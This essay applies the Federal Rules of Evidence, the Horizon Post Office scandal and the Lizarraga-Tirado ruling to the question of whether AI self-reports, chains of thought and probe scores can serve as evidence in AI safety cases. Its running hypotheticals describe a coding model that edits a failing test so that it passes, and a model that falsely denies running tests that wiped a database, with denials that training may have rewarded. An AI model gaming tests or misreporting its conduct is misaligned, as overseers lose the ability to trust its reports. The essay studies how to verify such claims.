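# AI self-reports as evidence: testimony that needs a sponsor, or self-authenticating records?

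## What are a sponsoring witness and a self-authenticating record?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear engineers have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers now write them too. Suppose a developer prepares one for a model that repairs software. The model might cheat by editing a failing test so that it passes, instead of fixing the program. The developer claims that this did not happen in a trial run and cites three pieces of evidence. First, when an engineer asked the model afterwards whether it had tampered with the test, it said no. Second, the text the model wrote while it worked contains no plan to edit the test. Third, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognise some condition from a model's internal activity, gave the run a score of 0.03, where a score near 1 would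 suggest tampering.

The model's answer is a self-report, meaning an answer to a question about its own conduct, dispositions or internal states. The working text is its chain of thought, which a model writes while working towards an answer. The probe score is a readout, meaning the output of an interpretability tool applied to the model's internal activity. Interpretability tools are used to find out what goes on inside a model. Some readouts are numbers, like this one, and others are descriptions in words.

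Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Here the claim is that the model did not tamper with the test. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, roughly that a model which had tampered would have revealed it in at least one of the three places. They define evidence as an artefact that establishes facts "that can be trusted", so somebody still has to show that a given artefact deserves that trust. They propose a tool, the Validator, that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to verify the authenticity of the evidence, among other things.

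The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, set out what such a check consists of. They treat evidence that depends on a witness differently from records that a machine produces. The rules don't bind a developer or a reviewer (the person or body that decides whether a safety case is good enough), so applying them here is an analogy.

### Authentication and the witness with knowledge

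To use a bag of drugs found in a defendant's pocket as evidence, a prosecutor needs testimony from someone with personal knowledge of the bag, ideally the officer who found it. The first question that officer can expect is whether he or she recognises the exhibit. FLETC, which trains US federal law enforcement officers, uses this example to teach what lawyers call laying a foundation. The foundation is what must be shown about a piece of evidence before anyone may rely on it. The party that offers the evidence is its proponent, which is the prosecutor here and the developer in most safety cases. The officer is the sponsor, or sponsoring witness, a person who vouches for a piece of evidence and can face questions about it.

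Rule 901 contains the general requirement of authenticity. Under the official text from U.S. Courts, a party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is. The committee that drafted the rules treated authenticity as part of relevance. Its notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), give the example of a telephone conversation, which may be irrelevant if nobody can identify the speaker.

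Rule 901 sets a low bar. As Joseph explains in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, the judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find the item genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. So a court that "authenticates" an exhibit has found only that it clears this bar, and has not endorsed its contents.

Rule 901(b) lists ten ways to meet the requirement, as examples only. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017), in *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, consider the list flexible enough for all forms of evidence, including electronic evidence. Two of the ten are most relevant to AI systems.

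Rule 901(b)(1) allows a witness with knowledge to testify that an item is what its proponent claims. The drafters intended this to cover a broad range of testimony, from that of a person who watched someone sign a document to testimony that accounts for a packet of narcotics from the arrest, through the laboratory, to the courtroom. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the proponent instead describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. The drafters gave X-rays as a familiar example and computers as a recent one. Nobody has seen the bone that an X-ray film shows, but a radiographer can explain how the machine makes the picture and why the picture can be relied on.

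Lawyers disagree in borderline cases about whether a sponsoring witness must appear. Butler Snow's *Back to Gumbo Basics* describes litigation over hernia mesh implants in which the plaintiffs asked for a blanket ruling that they could present certain documents to the jury without one. The court agreed that a proponent does not always need a sponsoring witness, but it did not treat the documents as automatically admissible for that reason. A single letter may need several foundations, such as one for authenticity and another to overcome the rule against hearsay.

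### Hearsay and the business records exception

Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. Rule 802 excludes it unless an exception applies. Suppose a neighbour tells a police officer that she saw the defendant break a window, and the officer repeats this in court. The jury can watch the officer and the defence can question him, but he knows only that the neighbour said it.

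The drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) explain what the jury loses. Testimony can go wrong in perception, memory or narration. The neighbour may have misperceived what happened, misremembered it or described it badly. Some writers add insincerity, which the committee considered an aspect of the other three. Anglo-American courts set three conditions to guard against these failings: witnesses should testify under oath, in the presence of those who decide the facts, and subject to cross-examination. The committee put most weight on cross-examination, though it described the idea that cross-examination exposes errors as a belief, "or perhaps hope".

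Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what the proponent wants it to prove. A manufacturer can offer customers' letters of complaint to show why it cancelled a dealer's franchise, whether or not the complaints were fair. It also depends on who is speaking. Rule 801 defines a "statement" as a person's spoken or written assertion, or a person's conduct if he or she meant it as an assertion. The definition is limited to persons because the remedy for hearsay is an oath and cross-examination, and a thermometer cannot swear or answer questions. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, draws the usual conclusion that information a machine generates is not hearsay. The wording of Rule 801 does not settle whether a language model's sentences should be treated like a thermometer's reading or like a person's remark.

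Plenty of hearsay is dependable, and the rules admit it by classes. The class nearest to a developer's files is the business records exception, Rule 803(6). A hospital chart or a warehouse ledger can come in to prove the truth of its entries if the proponent meets four conditions:

1. Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event.
2. An organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
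3. Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
4. The custodian of the records or another qualified witness shows all this, in testimony or in a written certificate.

The opponent can still get the record excluded by showing that its source or method of preparation makes it untrustworthy. The conditions substitute for cross-examination. A clerk who fills in the same ledger every day, for people who will act on it, has little reason to make things up and will probably hear about mistakes.

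By analogy, a run sheet on which engineers enter each evaluation as they finish it looks like a business record. If someone questions the model weeks later because a review is coming up, its answer does not look like one, because it is late and nobody routinely collects such answers.

Many machine records fail these conditions because, as the *Judicature* article explains, their custodian neither wrote the content nor relied on its accuracy in the course of business. The article's example is the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who passed classified files to WikiLeaks. The prosecution offered a capture of a WikiLeaks page from the Wayback Machine, an archive whose software automatically saves copies of websites. The judge held that the capture was not a business record that a certificate could authenticate, and said she would admit it only if the archive's custodian travelled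 from San Francisco to Maryland to testify. Because the business-records exception did not cover such records, the proponent had to fly in a witness even when the other side had no real doubt that the item was genuine.

### The sponsor on paper

Rule 902 lists self-authenticating items, which the proponent can get admitted without outside evidence of authenticity. The older entries are mostly things that people seldom forge, such as public documents under seal, newspapers, and trade labels. The drafters cited decisions that accepted the labels on a Baby Ruth candy bar and a loaf of bread as sufficient proof of the maker. They explained that forging a seal is a crime and easy to detect, and that trademark law protects labels. They also insisted that the opposing party may always dispute an item's authenticity.

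A printout of a log has no seal and takes no skill to fake, so electronic records need a certificate to be self-authenticating. The rules provide for three kinds of certificate that matter here.

| Rule | What it covers | What the signer certifies |
|---|---|---|
| 902(11) | Records of a regularly conducted activity | The record meets the first three business-records conditions |
| 902(13) | Records that an electronic process or system generates | The process produces an accurate result |
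| 902(14) | Data copied from a device, storage medium or file | A digital check, usually of hash values, identifies the copy with the original |

A certificate under Rule 902(11) therefore helps with hearsay as well as authenticity. Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since December 2017, address only authenticity, and an authentic record may still be false.

The *Judicature* article uses a hypothetical lawsuit in Chicago over whether Susan Hall used her home computer to open files on a particular USB stick. Windows automatically records every USB device plugged into the computer in a database called the registry. A forensic technician in Boston prints the entry for the stick, which gives its manufacturer, model, serial number and last connection time. Before 2017, the technician would have had to testify in court about their qualifications, how Windows maintains the registry, how they examined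 the computer and how they produced the printout. Under Rule 902(13), the technician can instead sign a certificate stating that Windows regularly records this information, that the recording process produces an accurate result, and that the printout matches the registry on Hall's computer. The proponent must give the other side reasonable written notice and make the certificate and printout available for inspection. If the other side does not contest the process, the judge makes the finding on authenticity and the technician does not have to travel to Chicago to testify.

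The technician can sign without having written Windows. A signer qualifies by knowing enough about the process to explain it, and a court will accept that explanation from someone who never worked for the manufacturer.

Rule 902(14) deals with copies. In another of the article's examples, a technician called Smith copies a suspect's phone in San Diego and sends the copy to a colleague, Jones, who examines it in Atlanta to avoid disturbing the original. Smith compares the hash values of the original and the copy, which are numbers that an algorithm calculates from the entire contents of a file or drive. If the values differ, so do the contents; if they match, a difference is highly improbable. The rule lets Smith send a certificate instead of testifying, so the prosecution needs to call only Jones. A developer could similarly record a hash of the tampering run's transcript when the run ends,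 so that a reviewer can confirm months later that nobody has altered the file since.

Despite the term "self-authenticating," a person vouches for the record in both examples. In *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2016) explained that the certificate must contain information that would establish authenticity if a witness gave it at trial. A certificate without that information fails, as the same testimony would. According to Joseph, the signer sets out his or her qualifications, the substance of the testimony he or she would give, and the process that produced the exhibit. Bare conclusions are not enough, because they would not be enough in live testimony.

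A self-authenticating record therefore still has a sponsor, who certifies it in writing instead of testifying. Joseph notes that once the certificate is submitted, the burden shifts to the opponent to raise enough doubt about the record. The committee's reasons were economic. Parties kept paying to bring authentication witnesses to court, only for the other side to concede the point beforehand or leave the testimony unchallenged. The committee also recognised that a real challenge might require technical information about the system, and perhaps a forensic expert, and it made this a factor in whether the opponent had received fair notice. Without the notice, the inspection and the chance to object, the certificate would be much weaker than the testimony it replaces.

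In the safety case that opened this section, an unsigned probe score would not be self-authenticating even in the legal sense. It would need a signature from someone who could explain which model the developer probed, with which tool, and why the tool's results are accurate.

### Two ways to prove a photograph

Courts accept either approach for photographs. Under the first, "pictorial testimony", a witness who saw the scene testifies that the picture is a fair and accurate likeness. The foundation is the witness's own knowledge, which the picture illustrates. The UNC School of Government's *Surveillance Video* explains that video offered on this theory is admitted for illustrative purposes.

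The method doesn't work when nobody saw the scene. The evidence textbook chapter *§ 27.02 Photographs* gives X-rays and surveillance pictures as the cases that forced courts to find an alternative, the "silent witness" theory. Under this theory, the proponent proves the process that made the picture, as under Rule 901(b)(9), and the picture then counts as evidence in its own right. Quimbee's *United States v. Taylor*, a brief of a 1976 federal appeal, describes a clear example. Two robbers locked everyone in a bank into the vault before the bank's camera started. The defendants objected that no one could swear to the photographs' accuracy, since every potential witness had been in the vault. The prosecution called witnesses to explain how the film was loaded and developed, and the trial court admitted the pictures.

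A recording that serves as a silent witness still comes with a person who testifies about how it was made. Quimbee's *United States v. Rembert* summarises a 1988 case about robberies at cash machines, in which a supervisor from one of the banks told the court that the system took a photograph every three seconds and printed the date and time on each. She had not seen the robberies, but she could be questioned about the camera.

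There are other routes besides these two, as the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Mooney v. State* (2024) shows. Joshua Zimmerman was sitting in his car in Baltimore when someone shot him in the back. A camera on a nearby house recorded the street for 1 minute and 51 seconds. Zimmerman could vouch for what he saw before and after the shot, but he had not seen the shooting, and no witness explained how the camera worked. The defence wanted the court to insist on one theory or the other. According to The Daily Record's *MD high court hears argument on authentication of video* (2024), counsel argued that under pictorial testimony the sponsoring witness must have seen everything in the video. The court disagreed, with one judge dissenting. Zimmerman's testimony authenticated the parts he had witnessed. For the rest, the judges relied on circumstances: the shooting came between events he could confirm,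 he saw no sign of editing, and a detective had obtained the footage from a resident who was not involved. A reasonable juror could conclude from this that the video was more likely than not what the prosecution claimed.

Maryland's judges could assume that cameras mostly record what is in front of them, but convincing fakes make that assumption somewhat less safe. The U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the federal committee had drafted but not approved a new Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. An opponent would first have to produce evidence sufficient to support a finding that an item is a deepfake. If the opponent did so, the proponent would need to prove that the item is probably genuine.

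Of the three items in the tampering case, the probe score is most like the vault photographs. No engineer observes tampering in a model's internal activity and then confirms that a score of 0.03 represents it accurately, so any foundation for the score has to come from proof about the probe.

### Miss rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

Rule 901(b)(9) calls for a process that produces an accurate result but does not specify how accurate it must be. Researchers who test detectors measure this as reliability, meaning that the process behind an item usually gives correct results on questions of this kind.

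A detector's miss rate is the share of bad cases it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. If a probe misses 20 of 100 runs in which the model tampered and flags 5 of 100 clean runs, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 5%. You need both rates to judge a detector, because it could get a 0% miss rate by flagging every case or a 0% false alarm rate by flagging none.

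Most detectors give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Suppose a probe gives three tampered runs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean runs scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, it misses one of the three tampered runs and flags no clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 means it catches all three tampered runs but also flags one of the four clean runs.

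AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the detector's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting as half. The seven runs above make 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a tampered run and a clean one. The tampered run scores higher in every pair except the one where it has 0.4 and the clean run has 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

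A developer who uses a detector has to pick one threshold, though, and a detector with a high AUROC can still have a high miss rate at the threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable. All of these figures also come from runs where the researchers already knew the answer, often because they had arranged the tampering themselves. How far the figures apply to a new run depends on how closely it resembles those runs.

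## Does showing that a record is genuine show that it is true?

Showing that a record is genuine does not show that it is true. Suppose the clock on Susan Hall's computer was running a day fast when somebody plugged in the USB stick. Windows would have written the wrong time into the registry, and the technician in Boston would have printed an exact copy of the wrong entry.

The committee behind Rule 902(13) wrote in its note on the rule that a certificate authenticating computer output "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, includes that line in a draft note on AI evidence in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He uses it to explain why a certificate is not enough for output that amounts to expert opinion.

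### Two thresholds

The accuracy of a record can still be disputed after someone signs a Rule 902(13) certificate, even though the signer has to state that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 901 sets a low standard, which an item can meet even if the judge personally doubts that the process is accurate.

Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, demands more. The proponent must persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not:

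1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. Reliable principles and methods produced it.
4. The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The committee added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule in 2023 because, as Furman recounts, many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight for the jury.

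The two standards can lead to opposite rulings on the same machine's output. A judge who thinks a program is probably unreliable, but accepts that a reasonable juror could disagree, should find Rule 901 satisfied but exclude the output if Rule 702 applies.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not cover a machine's output when no expert testifies about it. Suppose the police run a blurred image through a facial recognition program and get a match. If an expert bases her opinion on the match, Rule 702 applies to her methods, including the program. If the officer who ran the program reports the match, or the prosecutor files a certificate under Rule 902(13), it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies. The hearsay rule probably gives no protection unless lawmakers extend it to AI output, as some scholars propose.

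In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. If a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would have applied to the same content from a witness, a court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings on the draft rule and received more than 70 written comments. Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called it redundant because the rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis. A few commenters wanted to wait and see how AI develops. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association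 replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because it wanted to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts, according to ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

Others accepted the draft rule's aim but objected to its wording. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the draft would probably bring more unreliable evidence into court. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad, since its plain meaning covers household appliances and mobile phones. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), a witness criticised the draft for borrowing Rule 702's wording. The witness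 thought the committee should write standards for machines directly, so that judges would not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". The drawback is that the same AI output would then face different requirements depending on whether an expert presented it.

The dispute closest to safety cases was over whether AI output should ever be admitted as evidence without an expert to lay its foundation. Some commenters said it never should. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could prove a system reliable without an expert, and that a rule requiring one would look outmoded if AI became "self-validating".

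In May 2026 the committee settled on a compromise between these positions. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, and it requires the proponent to notify the other side. The proponent must still establish the four requirements and ordinarily must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court may accept other proof. The draft note gives the example of convincing validation tests along with objective studies that show a low error rate.

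The note also lists what a court should usually look at:

- **Inputs.** Are they good enough to give a valid output? In particular, do the training data represent the population in the case?
- **Validation.** Has anyone tested the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case?
- **Records.** What does the system keep, what does it delete, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
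- **Independent evaluation and access.** Has anyone independent of the developer evaluated the system? Can the opponent and outside evaluators get at it, for example through research licences?
- **Explanation.** Has the opponent received enough information about how and why the process works?

Nobody wrote these questions for safety cases, but they apply well to the tampering probe. Suppose a developer trained the probe on runs in which engineers had told an older model to cheat, and now applies it to a newer model that had no such instructions. The first two questions address this weakness directly. A certificate could accurately record which probe the developer ran and what score it produced without answering either question.

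Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent may overcome this by calling an expert on how the machine was trained and by proving a low error rate, for instance through validation studies. So the committee would accept measured accuracy in place of a full account of the mechanism, as long as somebody competent presents it. It still worries that jurors cannot watch a program being cross-examined as they can an expert. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

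None of this is law. The committee decided in May to have technical experts examine the redraft before putting it out for comment, and it scheduled a symposium for 15 October 2026. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the symposium was meant to evaluate whether Rule 707 and draft Rule 901(c), on fabricated evidence, were necessary and, if so, how to word them. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The obstacles it listed were the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking relative to the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI.

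A developer therefore can't cite Rule 707 as a settled legal standard. But its factors are the most careful list of questions that a US rulemaking body has drawn up for AI output presented without an expert.

### What courts do with Rule 901(b)(9)

In the same debate, Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, argued that the existing Rule 901(b)(9) is in the wrong place and should be repealed. The other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways to authenticate a particular letter, recording or image. This one covers a system that can produce any number of items, and it requires evidence that the system is accurate, which is a matter of reliability. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, agreed that the provision confuses authenticity with reliability, but warned that repeal might make it harder to authenticate readings from simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors.

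*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, tested that warning against the case law. Its search for federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that dealt with authentication under the provision found only nineteen. Nearly all concerned phones, computers, GPS units and similar devices, and none involved a scale or a blood pressure monitor. The proponent had used Rule 901(b)(9) to authenticate the item in only two. Thirteen opinions also mentioned the ordinary alternative, a witness with knowledge.

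Nineteen opinions is a small sample, and it leaves out every case in which nobody argued or the judge wrote nothing. It is better evidence of how judges reason about the provision than of how often lawyers use it. And several of the judges did run the two questions together:

- A court in Louisiana, dealing with Google Earth screenshots of a roof, relied on an earlier appeal ruling that the proponent would have to establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy. Showing that the pictures really came from Google Earth would take much less.
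- A court in New York refused to admit, as a category, spreadsheets of a defendant's encrypted messages, because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their "origins or reliability".
- A court in Mississippi held that data on a UPS truck's movements did not authenticate themselves, because nothing in the certificates addressed the accuracy of the process.

The spreadsheets were the only evidence in the sample that AI had allegedly helped to produce, by decrypting and organising the messages. Capra has since suggested that the judge arguably made a mistake by treating a question of reliability as one of authenticity. The two are easy to confuse because authentication under Rule 901(b)(9) involves showing that a process produces an accurate result.

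In a 2021 case about a grocery store, a New York court suggested that an algorithm's output would need an expert report but the underlying data would not. An AI developer could divide its own evidence the same way. An engineer who runs the logging system can vouch for the stored record of a run, but someone who understands the probe has to vouch for the probe score calculated from that run.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* concludes that the committee should keep the provision for now. The redrafted Rule 707 covers only AI, so without Rule 901(b)(9), a lay witness could present output from ordinary software to a jury with no check on its reliability.

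### Horizon and the English presumption

England removed a check of that kind in 2000. Until then, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a computer-produced document to prove the facts stated in it only by showing two things. First, there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. Second, the computer had been operating properly at the time, or any fault had not affected the document. A certificate from someone responsible for the computer's operation could show both.

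Courts did not require much of the witnesses who vouched for computer records. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the prosecution relied on till rolls to show that nobody had paid for the goods. A store detective testified that the tills had given no trouble. The House of Lords held that this was enough, because the witness only had to be familiar with how the computer operated, not an expert.

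The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It argued that most errors come from people entering wrong data, which the section did nothing about, and that computers were becoming too complex for anyone to examine and certify in full. Without the section, courts could rely on the old common law presumption that a mechanical instrument was in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000.

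Under the presumption, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working only if the defendant can point to evidence of a fault. That is reasonable for traffic lights, since other drivers would have noticed if the lights were stuck on green. It works badly when the only people who know about the faults work for the other side.

At the time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, a new branch accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of those cases. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. A Fujitsu engineer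 gave evidence for the prosecution at her trial.

A 2015 incident in Dalmellington, Scotland, shows how genuine entries could be false. A sub-postmistress was transferring £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch when the screen froze, so she pressed Enter repeatedly. Horizon recorded a new transfer each time, for a total of £32,000, which left her £24,000 short. A check of the stored data for later changes would have found none, because Horizon had made all four entries at the times recorded, even though three of the transfers had never happened.

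In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, ruling on a claim by some 550 sub-postmasters, found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, so in some cases it was unclear even who had made an entry. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

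Section 69 probably would not have prevented all this. After *Shephard*, a manager who sincerely believed in Horizon could probably have signed the certificate, and Misra's jury did hear from a witness who knew the system well. The defendants lacked Fujitsu's record of known errors and the means to test the system themselves. The access and independent evaluation in the draft note to Rule 707 would have addressed these gaps more directly than a signed certificate. But Horizon was accounting software and would probably fall outside the redraft's definition of AI.

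The 2024 Act dealt with the convictions but did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence, and took responses until April. The Ministry suggested leaving material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs, out of scope. This distinction resembles the one the New York court drew between an algorithm's output and its data.

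### What a model's log proves

A developer who wants a reviewer to trust a transcript can record four things with it. Each establishes something about where the transcript came from but leaves open a question that more record-keeping cannot answer.

| Item recorded | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the transcript | The file has not changed since the developer took the hash | Whether the logging software captured everything before that |
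| Model version | Which model wrote the text | Whether that model answers such questions accurately |
| Full prompt | What the model had in front of it, including instructions that users do not see | Whether a different wording would have produced a different answer |
| Sampling settings | How the software chose each word from the model's probabilities | Whether the answer is typical |

The last two rows matter more for a language model than for a camera. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so the same question can get a yes one time and a no the next. A hidden instruction never to admit a mistake would also make a denial weaker evidence. A reviewer who has the prompt and the settings can look for such an instruction and repeat the question many times.

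A hash is weak evidence that a file is unaltered if the developer alone holds both, because the developer can edit the file and calculate a new hash. The evidence is much stronger if the developer gives the hash to someone else as soon as the run ends.

A genuine record can also be incomplete. An engineer might ask the model twenty times whether it tampered with the test, get nineteen denials and one confession, and include only one of the denials in the safety case. That transcript would pass every check in the table. To rule this out, the developer has to log every attempt and tell the reviewer how many there were.

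Suppose the developer does all of this. The reviewer now knows that this model, given this prompt, produced the words "I did not edit the test". For some claims, that is enough. If the developer claims that the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a genuine transcript of a refusal is direct evidence, because the refusal is the behaviour in question. In the tampering case, the claim is about what happened earlier to a file. The hash shows that nobody changed the denial afterwards, but it would show the same if the denial were false.

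The same transcript may contain better evidence than the denial. The software that runs the model's commands usually keeps its own record of which files they changed. If that record is genuine and complete and shows no change to the test file, the reviewer hardly needs the model's denial.

### When a log can answer the question

Even a log that is genuine and correct in every entry may not contain the answer to a given question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) offers a criterion for telling when a log does answer a yes-or-no question about a specific event, such as whether protected data left a company's systems or whether a human could have intervened in time.

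Under Janssen's definition, a record answers a question if some procedure can work out the correct answer from the record alone, in every case the question covers. So if two histories would leave identical records, but the true answer is yes for one and no for the other, the record cannot answer the question, however carefully anyone protects it.

Janssen argues that a record needs two features to pass. The first is a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the categories the question uses. The second is the relation between events that the answer depends on, such as whether one piece of information derives from another or whether someone had authority when they acted.

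His main example has two AI agents working for the same firm. Agent A is allowed to read a deal room that holds confidential information about a merger, and Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that A read and B sent, both with permission. The firm needs to know whether anything A read reached the desk through B, but the log is the same whether it did or not. A cryptographic seal would prove only that nobody had altered the log. The firm can find out only if the log marks the deal room as confidential and the desk as off limits to that information, and traces what B sent back to its sources.

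Janssen does not discuss test tampering, but the same criterion applies. Suppose an entry in the log shows that the model wrote to a file called `test_login.py` at 14:02, with permission. The entry would be identical whether an engineer had asked the model to update an outdated test or the model had failed to fix the program and weakened the test so that it would pass. The log would have to identify the file as a test that the model was supposed to leave alone and record whether anyone had authorised the change. It would also have to connect the edit to the later pass, for example by storing the version of the test that ran.

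The criterion is a minimum, so a record can meet it and still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest. Janssen writes that it "buys legibility, not truthfulness". It is also untested. He has published a plan to give three panels of experts the same cases, the first with a bare log, the second with a log that traces derivation, and the third with a log that also includes categories. If the first panel did about as well as the third on the questions that depend on relations, he would count the criterion as false or trivial for that setting. The logical core does not depend on the experiment, since nobody can recover from a record what it does not contain. The panels could show whether experts in practice use context to fill in what is missing.

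The criterion does not cover every claim a developer might make in a safety case. Janssen excludes whatever goes on inside a model, because a log of actions does not capture it. He also excludes statistical properties of behaviour, such as fairness and robustness. The claim that a model tampers with tests in fewer than one run in a thousand is also statistical, so no single log can establish it. The developer would need logs of many thousands of runs, each good enough to show whether the model tampered with the tests.

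## Is a machine's output a statement or an instrument reading?

The Federal Rules of Evidence limit hearsay to statements made by persons, and they were not written for machines that answer questions in the first person.

Some test suites clear the database before they start, so running one against live data can destroy it. Suppose a company loses its data this way while a coding model is working on its systems. An engineer asks the model what it did, and it answers, "I did not run the tests." The model's developer offers this answer as evidence that the model was not to blame. If a human contractor had written it, it would be hearsay, and the contractor would normally have to answer questions in court. If the evidence were a thermometer reading, the court would instead want to know whether the thermometer was accurate.

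### The tack on the map

US courts usually hold that machine output is not hearsay because no person is speaking. Kozinski (2015) applied this view to a map in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*. Border Patrol agents had arrested Lizarraga-Tirado at night in 2003, in a remote area near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said that he was still in Mexico and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident. One agent testified that she had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device. The government then introduced a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack, labelled with those coordinates, on the US side of the border.

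The defence objected that both the image and the tack were hearsay. Kozinski, writing for a federal appeal court, readily found that the image was not hearsay because, like any photograph, it shows a scene and makes no assertion. The tack was harder, because a labelled marker on a map asserts that something is at that spot. If a person had placed and labelled it by hand, he wrote, it would be "classic hearsay", like an X on a paper map marked "hidden treasure". The two kinds of tack can look identical. *Case o' The Week* (2015), a blog post on the ruling, showed readers one of each and asked them to guess which was which.

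No witness had explained how the tack got onto the image, so the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth, got the same tack, and were satisfied that the program had placed it. A person had supplied the coordinates, but the program had worked out where to put the tack, so the assertion was the program's and the hearsay rule did not apply. For the same reason, the court found no violation of the defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him.

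Kozinski accepted that machines can malfunction or give inconsistent results, and that people can tamper with them, but he treated these as problems for the rules on authentication. The defence had not raised an authentication objection. If it had, the government would have had to establish that Google Earth was reliable and accurate, perhaps by calling one of its programmers or someone who often worked with it.

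By this reasoning, the model's sentence is not hearsay either, because the model produced the words and the engineer only asked a question. But the judges could easily check the tack, since Google Earth puts the same coordinates in the same place every time and anyone can compare the result with another map. If the judges had typed the engineer's question into the coding model, they would have learned how the model answers such questions, but not who cleared the database.

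### Machines as sources

The law professor Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), agrees that machine output is not hearsay but denies that courts can therefore treat it like any other physical object. Once a witness has established where a bloodstained knife came from, jurors can look at the knife and draw their own conclusions. They can't do that with a breath-test reading of 0.09, because its value as evidence depends on whether the machine is credible. Roth identifies three "black box dangers" in such evidence that correspond to the failings of human witnesses.

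The danger Roth calls falsehood by design arises when people build a machine to mislead, as Volkswagen's engineers did with software that reported misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. It also arises when a machine learns to mislead. In one experiment she cites, robots searching for food learned to suppress information that would have led other robots to it. The developer need not intend this. The coding model might deny having run the tests, whether or not it had, if training rewarded it for answers that reassured people.

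A machine is inarticulate when its analysis is sound but its output misleads people. An eyewitness who says she is "damn sure" may mean 80% sure, while the jury takes it to mean 99%. A fading battery can make an 8 on a digital thermometer look like a 6. Readers might take "the tests" in the model's sentence to mean the full suite, when the model had run only one test, the one that cleared the database.

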